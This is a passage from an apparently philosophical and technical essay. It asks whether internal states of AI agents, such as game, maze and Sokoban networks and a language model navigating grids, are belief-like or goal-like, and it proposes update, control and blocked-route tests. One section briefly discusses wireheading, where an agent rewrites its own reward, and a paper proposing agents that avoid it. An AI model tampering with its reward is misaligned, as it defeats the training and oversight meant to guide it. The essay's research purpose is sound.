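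The researchers could not make the edit at just one layer. Later layers drew on the earlier moves again and partly restored the true board, so the edit had to be repeated at every layer up to the last. The researchers treated this as a technical obstacle, but it is also evidence about direction of fit. The representation moved back towards what the evidence supported, which is close to the disposition to lapse in Smith's definition. A goal-like representation of a black tile would not be expected to change just because the tile was actually white.

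The study covers the update test and shows that the network uses the representation. It leaves out the control test, which would require editing the representation, letting the network play, and checking whether the real board came to match the edited representation.

### Edited cheese in a maze

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* studies a network that takes an image of a maze as input and moves through the maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

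About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each laid out like a small map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, the researchers saw high activations at the cheese's position, and the high activations moved when the cheese did. This is an update test, although the researchers judged the channels by eye without computing a score.

They then replaced the 11 channels with activations from a different maze and checked the most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner divide. When the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, that action changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the action changed in 11%, which serves as the baseline.

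In another experiment, the researchers raised one of 32,768 activations, at a position they chose, and the network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the step probabilities along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-step probabilities, not arrival rates. At a mean of 0.647, the agent has only about a 1.3% chance of following a ten-step path exactly, although it can also arrive after correcting a wrong turn.

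The researchers call the channels goal representations. They resemble the corridor agent's state c, which was belief-like towards "the cheese is on square v" and goal-like towards "the agent is on square v". The imagined red light could have separated those readings by making the agent avoid cheese, and the maze network's preference for the top right corner does something similar. When the cheese is far from that corner, the network sometimes doesn't go to it, and sometimes doesn't go to an edited position either. Unlike "be here", the reading "the cheese is here" fits the channels even when the network doesn't go for the cheese. We should therefore expect some redirections to fail if the channels are primarily belief-like.

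Other failures are due to the edit. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than editing all 11 channels did, so the researchers concluded that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

The top-right corner is a better candidate for a goal, since nothing in the picture marks it as a target. The researchers compared the network's activations for a maze with those for a version whose path reached higher at the top right. Adding the difference in activations made the network more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the network less likely to go there. Because the mazes had different layouts, the difference in activations could also represent how far the path extends, which would be belief-like. An update test might have helped to decide whether it was belief-like or goal-like.

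### A forecast that is also a plan

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls onto target squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on an agent trained on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes and four targets. The agent is "model-free", meaning its designers did not build in a separate component for predicting what each action would do. Its memory has the same 8-by-8 layout as the level, and the agent updates this memory three times before each move.

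The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it, if at all. Another probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, if at all. To get the labels, they ran the agent to the end of each level and recorded what it did. This avoids Chalmers's worry about where the labels for goals would come from, but the labels record what happened rather than what the agent was aiming at, so a probe that predicts them well might be detecting either a forecast or a plan.

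The simplest probes each took only the 32 activations for one square as input, and they did far better than probes given the level itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, often within the agent's first few moves.

#### Editing the route

For the control test, the researchers made 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The unedited agent takes the short route. The edit added the probe's direction for "never" to every square on the short route, and the direction for entering (in the agent levels) or pushing (in the box levels) to the first square of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers used random directions of a similar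 size.

| Edited content | Layer | Success with the probe's direction | Success with a random direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent will walk | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 60.9 points |
| Where the agent will walk | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 60.3 points |
| Where the agent will walk | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 71.0 points |
| Where a box will go | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% | 24.7 points |
| Where a box will go | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% | 41.8 points |
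| Where a box will go | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% | 76.5 points |

The world came to match the edited content in most of these levels, so the control score is high. But in five of the six rows, random edits also produced the long route in about 30% of levels, and the rate varied greatly between random directions. For boxes at the first layer, the probe's direction added only about 25 points over the random baseline.

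It is also unclear which part of the edit made it work. When the researchers left out the "never" directions, the success rate fell, much more for edits to the agent's own path than for edits to the boxes' paths. Marking a square "never" may have the same effect as a wall, in which case the network would treat the short path as closed and take the long one because it was the only one left. The edit would then have changed something belief-like and left the agent's goal unchanged. The box edits are better evidence of a plan because they depended less on "never".

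A further experiment comes closer to ruling this out. In its levels, one box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of 200 such levels unless the researchers made it wait for a few steps, which gave its memory time to update. With enough waiting, it solved most of them.

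The researchers could replace the waiting with an edit that added, at the entrance to the corridor, the direction for the agent stepping into it. At the second layer, this edit often led the agent to push the first box out of the way and solve the level, although nothing in the edit concerned that box. The network had changed another part of its plan in a way that let the edited part come true. Ward requires a directive representation to be able to bring about its outcome through different behaviours, and this result is at least broadly consistent with that requirement. It is also less plausible here that the edit represented something like a wall, because it marked a square to enter, not one to avoid.

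#### Changing the level

In five published examples, the researchers also added a wall across the planned route while the agent was playing, and each time the decoded route changed to go around it. In another five, they removed a wall to open a shorter route, and the decoded route changed in three. These are selected examples, not a count over many levels, so they can't be used to calculate an update score.

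Both a forecast and a plan should change in response to a new wall, so such a change does not distinguish them. Someone who intends to cross a bridge on the way to the station will change the intention on learning that the bridge is closed, and someone who is merely predicting the route will change the prediction. The decoded content is about what the agent will do, so a proper update test would change what the agent does. An experimenter could steer the agent part of the way along the long route, stopping while it would still be quicker to turn back. If the decoded arrows changed to the long route, this would suggest a forecast. If they kept pointing to the short route and the agent returned to that route when released, this would suggest a plan.

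The researchers did not try this. Making the agent wait would not test the same thing, because the arrows show where the agent will go next, not when, so standing still is consistent with them. The decoded plans became more accurate during the wait.

The levels without an agent are more informative. With nobody to push the boxes, an accurate forecast would have been "never" on every square. The decoded arrows still formed routes from boxes to targets, which suggests that the network looks for ways to solve the level rather than forecasting what will happen. But every training level had an agent, so the network had no chance to learn that boxes stay put without one. On some of these boards the routes vanished after many steps, and the researchers do not know why. The network might have stopped forecasting pushes because nothing was moving, or it might have dropped a plan that was making no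 progress.

The plans also changed when nothing in the world had. In one level, the decoded routes first led two boxes to the same target. One of these boxes could reach no other target, and within a few updates the other box's route led elsewhere. This is similar to Sobel and Copp's point that an intention can give way to a new desire, except that in Sokoban one part of a plan gives way to another. An experimenter who saw a representation change without knowing what caused the change could think that a belief had been revised.

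Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to running both tests on the same representation and content, because the researchers used the same probes to edit routes and to watch them change. The maze study also included both tests, but its update test concerned where the cheese was, while its control test concerned where the agent went. Neither study reports both an update score and a control score for the same content.

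### A language model on a grid

The Sokoban agent learned during training what to do with boxes, whereas the agent that Arghal and colleagues studied, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, gets its task from a written prompt. Before each move, it receives the whole grid as text, with A marking its position, G the goal and # the walls, and an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible. It writes some reasoning and then chooses a direction.

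The researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the best moves from each square and counted how often the agent chose one. They ran the agent ten times on each of 300 grids. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on 7-by-7 grids to 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% on the densest mazes. Mirroring or rotating the grid made no significant difference, nor did swapping the start and the goal. Since the agent did about as well after the swap, it was evidently taking its target from the prompt rather than heading for a particular part of the grid.

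The agent also had a tendency that the prompt doesn't explain. When a locked door was in its way, it always collected the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. On grids with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A goal-like representation of having the key could explain this, but so could a habit without one, like the feature for sycophancy that Chalmers discusses. The study's map probes did not cover keys, so they can't show which explanation is right.

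#### What the probes recovered

The probes read activations just before and just after the model's reasoning. Before the reasoning, they marked the correct square as the goal in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the grid, and the agent's square in 72% to 100%. They also marked neighbouring squares, which blurred the decoded maps. The single most likely square for the goal and for the agent was less than two steps from the true one on average, even on the largest grids. The probes were worse at finding walls. The overall accuracy of the maps fell from about 75% before the reasoning to about 60% after it.

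The next move, by contrast, was easier to decode after the reasoning than before it. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it could not use its first predictions to guess the later ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. For longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning were more useful, but even then the decoder got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore contain a little information about later moves. As in Sokoban, the labels were the moves the agent went on to make, so the results could not show whether that information was a plan or a forecast.

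The decoded goal location has the content "the goal square is at v", which a model that only had to describe the grid might also represent, so its name doesn't show that it is goal-like. One test would be to keep the grid and change the instruction, for example by asking the model to stay away from G. If the probe still decoded G's location equally well, it would be decoding a fact about the grid, and any representation of the model's goal would have to be elsewhere.

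#### Moves judged by the decoded map

The decoded map accounted for 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves, but Arghal and colleagues also report less favourable results. Averaged over grid sizes, 82.5% of all moves were right on the decoded map, but 86.9% were right on the real grid. An accurate copy of the agent's own picture of the grid should predict the agent's moves at least as well as the real grid does. Depending on grid size, between 61.1% and 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid. Many of the map's errors must therefore come from the probe, not the agent.

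The researchers attribute the gap to reducing each blurry region to a single square. When they allowed several likely positions for the agent and the goal, the score rose above the real grid's score. But if a move counts as right whenever it suits any of these positions, the score will rise even with a poor map, because more moves will count. A fairer comparison would allow the same number of positions around the true agent and goal on the real grid.

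#### What the edits tested

The researchers used pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and had no best move in common. They ran the model on one grid and copied in activations from its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers did change it, whether at the text of the grid or at the token just before the action. In a separate check, both grids in each pair called for the same move, and the model kept that move in all 144 attempts, so the edits were not simply disrupting the model.

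This is still not a control test. Copying every layer's activations at the text of the grid is much like giving the model another grid to read. Copying them just before the action may transfer only the chosen move, without any goal. The researchers also recorded only the next move, and editing either the agent's position or the goal's position can change that move.

Repeating the edits until the agent stopped would have separated the two cases. The agent should go to the new square and stay there if the model keeps representing the goal at that square, but go astray if the model keeps representing the agent there, as the corridor agent did when the experimenter held s at a false value. The update test would be easier to score, because the experimenter could compare the squares decoded by the probes before and after moving A or G. Persistence would be hard to test in this setup, since the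 model reads the whole grid afresh at every step.

### Whether descriptions and goals develop separately

These experiments assume that an experimenter can change what a network represents as its goal without changing how it describes the world. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* casts doubt on this assumption by arguing that the description of a situation and its evaluation arise together from a goal. Standard theories of reinforcement learning treat the two as separate components, with the description coming first.

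The paper treats a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Someone who is walking to a park and cares only about getting there doesn't need to distinguish between routes. If she also wants a coffee on the way, she has to distinguish routes that pass the café from those that don't. The paper traces the idea to the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that we group things under a concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants to drink may class very different objects as cups.

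The argument is theoretical, but some of the results above fit it. The language model's activations gave the positions of the agent and the goal more reliably than the walls' positions, and the map became harder to read from them as the next move became easier to read. The Sokoban agent's memory represents squares in terms of what will happen on them, although the researchers chose which representations to look for, so the memory may contain others less related to the agent's purposes. The Othello network represents the whole board even though it was not trained to win, but it needed the whole board to predict legal moves, which was its task.

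Beliefs and goals can have different directions of fit even if goals determine which distinctions a network draws. A map might show only petrol stations because drivers need petrol, but if one of the stations has closed, the map is wrong however much a driver needs petrol. Similarly, a network may represent a door only because it has to get through, and the representation may still change whenever the door does.

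If the paper is right that a new goal changes how the network groups situations, a decoder trained under the old goal may misread the network's beliefs after the experimenter edits the goal. She could check this directly in a goal-conditioned agent. She could train a decoder for "the door is open" on runs in which the robot's target is room 3, then show the network the same camera images with room 8 as the target. If the decoder works equally well, she can keep using it to read the belief after she edits the target. Otherwise, she will need a new decoder for each goal.

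## Value estimates, subgoals and self-fulfilling predictions

A goal-conditioned agent receives its target from outside. Many reinforcement learners are given no target and must learn from experience which situations lead to reward. They often store what they learn as value estimates, which are predictions of the reward that will follow a state or an action. A value estimate changes when experience contradicts it, like a belief, but it also helps determine what the agent does next, like a goal.

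Value differs from reward. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, illustrates this with making coffee. Drinking the coffee is worthwhile in itself, so it brings reward. Grinding the beans almost certainly isn't, but it has value because it leads to the coffee. Value also depends on what the agent will do later, since ground beans are worth little to someone about to go out without brewing them.

### One update to an estimate

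Suppose the robot is in a hall with a door on the left and another on the right. It estimates that going left will bring 5 points in total and going right 4.5, so it goes left. It earns 1 point for passing through the door and reaches a landing, where it estimates that 2 more points are to come. The total now looks like 3 instead of 5. Temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training value estimates, corrects the old estimate by part of the difference:

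error = reward + next estimate − old estimate = 1 + 2 − 5 = −2

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × error = 5 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4

With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot corrects half of the error in one update. (There is no discount, so later points count as much as immediate ones.) The next time the robot is in the hall, its estimate is 4 for left and still 4.5 for right, so it goes right.

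Haas compares this method to weather forecasting. If Monday's forecast gives a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60%, the forecaster can learn from the difference without waiting for Saturday. The robot also learns before it knows its final score, but part of its evidence is another estimate. If the landing really leads to 6 more points, going left is worth 7, and the update moved the estimate away from the truth. An experimenter therefore has to follow the estimate over many runs.

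She can now apply both tests to the content "going left will bring v points in total". If the route still gives 1 point and the landing 2, repeated visits move the estimate from 5 to 4, 3.5, 3.25 and so on towards 3, which means the state follows the world. For the control test, she overwrites the estimate with 8. The robot goes left and still earns 3 points, so the control score is 0.

"Go left" is a poor interpretation of an estimate of 8, because the estimate affects the choice only by comparison with the other door's estimate. Overwriting the estimate with 8 makes "the robot goes left" true, but 4.6 would have had the same effect, and 8 would have had none if the right-hand door's estimate had been 9.

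The update test can easily give a false negative. After the first update the robot prefers the right-hand door, so it stops getting evidence about the left. Its estimate for the left-hand route would stay at 4 even if that route began to give a reward of 10. To avoid this, the experimenter has to make the robot go left.

She also has to leave learning switched on. Butlin points out in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that in ordinary training, the reward changes a network's weights only after the network has processed its input. If engineers lower the points after training ends, this will not change the estimate. The estimate may still fall when the camera shows something that went with low reward during training, such as a blocked landing.

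### The case for calling it belief-like

Research on brains supports reading value estimates as predictions, a point *What is to be Done?* makes about the values the brain attaches to eye movements. Dopamine neurons don't respond equally to expected and unexpected rewards of the same worth, as they would if they encoded pleasure itself. *What is to be Done?* concludes that they encode part of the difference between experienced and expected reward. This difference is the error term in the robot's update, and a value estimate that is corrected by such an error can be wrong in the way a belief can.

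The philosopher Carruthers extends this to desires in *Pleasure and Desire*. He argues that to desire something is to represent it as pleasant, and that pleasure represents how good something is for the organism's survival and reproduction. On this view, desires have correctness conditions, as beliefs do. They help to calculate expected value, and only the resulting intention and the automatic urge to move that comes with a desire have the world-to-mind direction. For the robot, this would make the numbers 4 and 4.5 belief-like and the decision to go right goal-like.

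Even an agent that could make its value estimates true by changing its own reward would not change it for that purpose. A robot that could rewrite its points would raise them as high as possible, rather than stop at 5 because its estimate was 5. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) discusses this kind of tampering, which researchers call wireheading, and proposes an agent that instead treats reward as evidence about what is really valuable and keeps a probability for each hypothesis, so that value is explicitly a matter of belief.

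### The case for a third kind

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (2021), Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues respond to philosophers who deny that skilled action, such as grasping a swirling leaf, needs representations. They argue that these philosophers take too much from perception when they assume that a representation must report how things are. The purpose of reinforcement learning is to find the best way of acting, so Rusanen and colleagues argue that we should judge its representations by how much reward they lead to, not by whether they are accurate.

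They add that reward is not a property of the physical world on its own. Sugar is usually rewarding for a capuchin monkey but not for a cat, and neither animal is mistaken about sugar. This is true of reward, but a value estimate can still be false, because it predicts how rewarding something will be for a particular animal. A monkey that expects much reward from a fruit and gets little has made an error, which its learning will correct.

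Haas (2023), in *The Evaluative Mind*, has a more promising argument for a separate kind of representation. She argues that the mind represents facts and also represents them as better or worse, and that these evaluations serve to select among alternatives. Evaluations depend on the agent's goals. Coffee is valuable first thing in the morning to someone who wants a productive day, but not late at night to someone who wants to sleep. A person's description of the coffee can stay the same while their evaluation of it changes.

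A defender of the belief-like reading could answer that, in the coffee example, the person's belief that coffee would help with what she is trying to do also changes. We therefore need a case in which a representation either predicts or selects, but not both.

Suppose an engineer adds 100 to all the robot's value estimates. The estimate is now 104 for left and 104.5 for right, so the robot still goes right, and every other choice also stays the same. The estimates work as well as before for selecting actions, but as predictions they are all wrong by 100.

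Temporal-difference learning eventually corrects the extra 100. In the middle of a run, the 100 appears in both the old estimate and the next one and cancels out, so 1 + 102 − 105 is still −2. But when a run ends, the method counts the next estimate as 0 because no more reward can follow. The extra 100 in the last estimate then no longer cancels out, so training lowers that estimate, and the correction spreads to earlier estimates over later runs. This training therefore preserves accuracy as well as the correct ranking. If a representation's function comes from what training preserves, predicting reward is at least one function of these estimates.

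### Learned values as desires

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes nevertheless calls learned values "desires". He is writing about model-based agents, which learn a model of the world and use it to plan. By desires he means whatever leads an agent to do one thing rather than another when it is considering both. He pictures the agent as a planner with a little demon in her head who edits her desires whenever they disagree with the reward. If she attaches 10 points of desire to an event and the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers the 10.

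The planner's desires stand for the network's learned predictions of immediate and long-term reward, and the demon stands for the learning rule. In this analogy, the result of the update test depends on whether we count the demon as part of the system. If we do, evidence about reward changes the desires, but if we consider the planner alone, her desires are mostly fixed between edits and determine which plans she prefers.

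Byrnes also argues that such an agent is generally not trying to maximise its reward. A child learns early that eating candy predicts a reward and later learns that some signals in the brain predict the same reward. By then the child already predicts the reward correctly, so the demon has no error to correct. The child still wants candy and doesn't automatically start to want the brain signals.

The candy example involves two contents. The estimate is belief-like, and its content is "eating candy will bring this much reward". The representation of eating candy, together with its high estimate, plays a goal-like role towards a different content, "I eat candy", because the planner looks for ways to get candy and may go to the shop if the jar is empty. If the estimate falls far enough, she stops looking. Byrnes's word is reasonable for the representation and the estimate together, but it would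 be misleading for the estimate alone.

Calling something a desire doesn't settle its direction of fit. According to *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, to desire something is to expect, in a certain way, that it will be rewarding, which makes every desire partly a prediction. Haas defines desire more broadly, as attributing reward or expected value to something, which also covers things people want only as a means to something else.

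### Subgoals and two kinds of bad news

A subgoal is a condition that an agent brings about as a means to another goal. Suppose the robot has to reach the far room, the door is locked, and the key is on a table. "The robot has the key" becomes a subgoal. If someone then unlocks the door, the robot should drop the subgoal and drive through. The robot would then be changing an internal state because of evidence, which seems to make the state belief-like.

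But a belief that the robot has the key lapses on evidence that the robot doesn't have it. The open lock is evidence that the robot doesn't need the key, whether or not it has one. An experimenter can separate these two kinds of evidence by varying the key and the lock independently.

| Situation | Belief that the robot has the key | Subgoal of having the key |
|---|---|---|
| No key, door locked | Absent | Active: the robot fetches the key |
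| Key in gripper, door locked | Present | Active: the robot keeps hold of it |
| No key, door unlocked | Absent | Inactive |
| Key in gripper, door unlocked | Present | Inactive: the robot may put it down |

The belief changes with the key, but the subgoal changes with the lock, so the subgoal passes the persistence test as long as the experimenter changes only whether p is true. The Sokoban agent redrew its routes around a new wall, which fits this pattern because the wall made the old route useless.

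In the table, the subgoal is active exactly when the door is locked, so an experimenter using a probe could mistake it for a belief that the door is locked. To rule this out, the experimenter can make the key useless without changing the lock, for example by opening a second doorway or moving the robot's target to the near side. This should remove the subgoal but leave a belief about the lock unchanged.

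The case is less clear if the key falls down a drain. The robot should give up the subgoal because it cannot get the key back, and this time the evidence does concern whether p is true. Some of the counterexamples to Smith's definition have this form, such as the desire for a car to be red now. Even so, a belief that the robot has the key should lapse as soon as the key is missing, whereas the subgoal should lapse only once the key is out of reach for good. The update test should therefore use cases where p is false but the agent can make it true.

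A desire can weaken because of evidence that bears on neither the truth of its content nor its usefulness. Someone who gets the holiday she wanted may find it dull and want such holidays less, even though the content of her desire is now true. *On Desire 2018. Part 53* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's definition of belief as trust in a representation that grows or shrinks as experience meets or violates the expectations it produces, and reports that he makes a similar claim about desire. If he is right, belief that p and desire that p both involve learning from disappointed expectations. They differ in whether the expectation was about p being true or about what p would be like.

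An agent may also fail to drop a subgoal that no longer helps. The language model's detours to a useless key may be an example. They could come from a habit, a goal of having keys, or an outdated estimate of what keys are worth. A high value for having the key would fit the goal and the outdated estimate equally well. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) raises a similar problem about learning what people value, and calls for models that express both that someone values an outcome and why.

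If an agent is still learning, more experience with unlocked doors should lower an outdated estimate of the key's value, because fetching the key repeatedly gains the agent nothing. Until then, the agent may represent the door as unlocked and still treat the key as worth fetching, much as one line in the Müller-Lyer illusion still looks longer to someone who knows the lines are equal. This resembles the view that a desire involves an appearance of value. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, argues that this view better explains how desires respond to evidence than does Gregory's view that desires are beliefs about reasons.

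### Forecasts that bring about what they forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) entry describes a case from Dennis Stampe. A tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault (miss both serves and lose the point). The thought makes him nervous, and he serves that way. His belief has disposed him to double-fault, although he has no desire to.

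A robot could do something similar. Suppose a door closes 20 seconds after the robot sets off, and the robot takes 15 seconds to reach it at full speed or 30 at its battery-saving speed. Its network forecasts whether the door will be shut on arrival, and the robot uses the slower speed if the forecast is "shut". Overwriting the forecast with "shut" therefore makes the robot arrive after the door has closed, while overwriting it with "open" makes it arrive in time. If someone closes the door early in view of the camera, the forecast changes to "shut". Both scores are therefore high, although nothing in the robot aims at a shut door.

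One reply in the philosophical literature appeals to function. Causing double faults is not what a belief about double faults is for, so the belief is not a desire. For a network this reply depends on the training history, which may not help. If engineers had rewarded the robot for correct forecasts, training might have kept the habit of slowing down precisely because it made the forecasts come true. (Some theories of action hold that all goals are predictions of this kind.)

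#### Blocking the usual route

Another reply leads to the blocked-route test, which doesn't require knowing a representation's history. The entry gives a common definition on which to desire p is to be disposed to take *whatever* actions one believes are likely to bring about p. An agent with a goal should therefore look for another way if its usual route to p is blocked. A self-fulfilling forecast brings about p through its particular side effects, and nothing replaces them if they stop working. The test is to block the current route and see whether the system looks for another.

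1. Overwrite the state and confirm that its content tends to come true.
2. Find out how this happens. In the example, the robot slows down.
3. Block that route, here by fixing the motors at full speed, but leave another route that the robot is able to use. Suppose it has learned to push doors shut with its base.
4. Overwrite the state again, repeating the edit if new observations would undo it, and count how often the content still comes true.
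5. Subtract how often it comes true with the same block and no edit.

In the notation of the control test, the result is

C_blocked = P(X = v | do(R = r_v), route blocked) − P(X = v | route blocked).

If the state is only a forecast, the robot reaches the door after 15 seconds and leaves it open, and C_blocked is close to 0. If the state represents a shut door as a goal, the robot pushes the door shut, and C_blocked is high.

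A low result is weaker evidence than a high one, because an agent may have a goal but know only one way to reach it, or may not realise that the usual way has stopped working. The experimenter therefore needs a second route that the agent has already used for other purposes.

A high result can mislead too, because a forecast may have several side effects that lead to the same outcome. Nerves might spoil a player's footwork as well as his swing, for example. So the experimenter can reverse the effect of the usual action instead of blocking it. Suppose a steady wind carries the nervous player's bad serves into the court. If he is merely nervous, he will go on serving badly and winning points, but if someone has bribed him to double-fault, he will notice the wind and start hitting the ball into the net. For the robot, the experimenter could change the timer so that the door starts shut and opens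 after 20 seconds, then give the robot time to learn this. A robot that aims to find the door shut should then hurry.

Value estimates can also be self-fulfilling. A robot that puts a low value on a narrow doorway will avoid it and never practice steering through it, so the doorway will remain worth little to that robot. Raising the estimate could lead the robot to practice, which could raise the true value. But a robot that aimed to make its estimates true would also have a reason to make an underestimated doorway worse, so that its value matched the estimate. Training for reward gives the robot no such reason.

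### Preferences that predict nothing

Subgoals and self-fulfilling forecasts require more careful tests, but not a new category. Value estimates are harder to classify. Their predictive content is belief-like, but that label leaves out how they affect action, which may be what a researcher most wants to know. For example, two robots with identical maps of a building could go to different rooms because they value the rooms differently.

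In work on whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad, Butlin suggests that a state that evaluates something must, roughly, track how good or bad the thing is and motivate suitable actions. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a value network that scores positions it might reach, and these scores make the program more likely to choose moves that lead to better positions. The action values that DQN computes for Atari games seem to Butlin more like feelings of motivation, because they come at the end of the evaluation instead of feeding into further processing.

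These conditions describe a role that a belief-like state can have in choosing actions, not a third direction of fit. When AlphaGo scores a losing position as a winning one, the score should change to fit the position, even though the score influences AlphaGo's moves.

Some reinforcement learners, however, store numbers that aren't predictions. They keep a preference for each action, raise it when the action earns more than the average reward, and lower it when the action earns less. The higher an action's preference is relative to the others, the more often the agent takes that action. A preference of 5 doesn't forecast any amount of reward, so it can't be too high or too low by itself, and no reward could show it to be false.

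Raising the preference for going left makes the robot go left more often. But it need not make the robot look for another way left if something blocks the door, so in Ward's terms the preference may be only a trigger. Preferences like these are the best case for a third category, since they rank actions without describing anything or setting an outcome to achieve. An experimenter can distinguish them from value estimates by adding 100 to all the numbers and letting the agent keep learning. A temporal-difference learner will gradually remove the extra 100, while a learner that stores only preferences will keep it and will choose and learn as it would have without the change.

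## Agents that treat goals as predictions

Preferences can select actions without predicting anything. Predictive processing, a family of theories about the brain, takes the opposite position and explains action by predictions alone. On this account, the brain has a model of the world and constantly uses it to predict the signals that will arrive from the senses. The mismatch between the predicted signal and the actual one is the prediction error, which the brain works to keep small. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), describe two ways of doing so. In perceptual inference, the brain revises the prediction to match the world. In active inference, it acts so that the world comes to match the prediction. (Many writers also use "active inference" for the whole scheme.)

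Suppose someone with her hand in her lap reaches for a mug. According to the theory, her brain predicts the signals her arm would send if her hand were already at the mug. The actual signals differ, and spinal reflexes reduce the error by moving the arm. The theory explains wanting the same way. A thirsty person predicts that she is drinking a glass of water and removes the error by drinking one. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Beyond desire* (2020) that a single construct can therefore play the role of both belief and desire.

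If Clark is right, an experimenter can't sort a system's predictions into two permanent groups. She has to find out how the system deals with the error in each case.

### One weight between revising and acting

A single parameter could determine whether an agent revises a prediction or acts to fulfil it, as in a robot designed to shake hands. The robot starts with an expectation of how the handshake will go, and the parameter sets how far it revises this expectation when it feels the other person's hand. Its handshake is forceful at a low setting, where it hardly revises the expectation, and weak at a high setting, where it goes along with whatever it feels.

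Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose the robot expects a grip of 10 and feels a grip of 4, and k is the weight it gives to what it feels. Then

new estimate = 10 + k × (4 − 10) = 10 − 6k

gap left for action = (10 − 6k) − 4 = 6(1 − k)

With k = 0.9, the estimate falls to 4.6, and the robot has to close a gap of 0.6 by squeezing. If k is 0.1 instead, the estimate is 9.4 and the gap is 5.4. The same stored number is almost entirely belief-like in the first case and almost entirely goal-like in the second, and values of k in between give intermediate degrees of each.

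In predictive processing, k depends on precision, which is how reliable the brain takes a signal or a prediction to be. In the simplest Bayesian calculation,

k = precision of the evidence / (precision of the evidence + precision of the prediction).

A weight of 0.1 therefore means that the robot treats its prediction as nine times as precise as its sense of touch. Precision can change with the situation, and the direction of fit changes with it. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism* (2020), call the direction of fit "a constant negotiation". A hunger striker temporarily gives a social or political expectation more precision than the expectation of a full stomach. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz may treat this self-image as something to live up to, then revise it when she finds that she is not very good at maths. In their view, the self-image has then changed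 from goal-like to belief-like.

However, a single weight cannot describe every state that the update and control tests can. Revision closes a share k of the robot's original gap and action closes the remaining 1 − k, so one share can rise only if the other falls. On the two tests, a self-fulfilling forecast can score high on both, and a supposition can score low on both.

Even with a low weight, the robot's expectation drifts toward what it senses over time, unlike a goal. Suppose someone locks the robot's motors and it keeps feeling a grip of 4. If the weight k stays the same, the gap after n updates is 6(1 − k)ⁿ. With k = 0.1, the gap is down to about 0.7 after 20 updates, so the expectation is now close to 4. A thermostat's setting would not drift if the heating broke. The robot's expectation works as a goal only if the robot acts faster than it revises the expectation, or if something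 keeps restoring it. An experimenter can therefore tell a slow belief from a goal by blocking action and checking whether the expectation drifts toward the sensed value.

To explain lasting goals, predictive processing therefore needs some predictions that hardly change at all. Critics ask which predictions these are and why.

### Why not stay in a dark room?

An animal whose brain only minimized its prediction errors should look for a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there. People and other animals don't behave like this. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem" in 2012.

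Predicting hunger doesn't motivate anyone to eat, so hunger alone doesn't explain why someone would leave a dark room. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. It cites the philosopher Colin Klein, who observes that he could lie there and correctly predict that he will get hungrier and hungrier and then die. Klein's *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) argues that the proposed solutions to this problem either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation.

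Another reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences* (2020), is that an agent has to keep its errors small over the long term, so it should explore now, even if this brings more surprises at first, because what it learns will improve its later predictions. This explains why an animal might look around a new place, but it is less convincing for someone who rereads a favourite poem. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), add the case of a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip, despite having little time left to benefit from better predictions. They also ask how long the "long term" is, since the theory can fit almost any behaviour if its defenders can choose the period after seeing the behaviour.

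Van de Cruys and colleagues propose that brains make optimistic predictions. An animal's brain, for example, keeps predicting adequate blood sugar even during a famine. If the animal stays in a room without food, the prediction error grows, and the animal can reduce it only by going out to eat. The same would apply to higher-level expectations, which people learn from parents and peers or form through habit.

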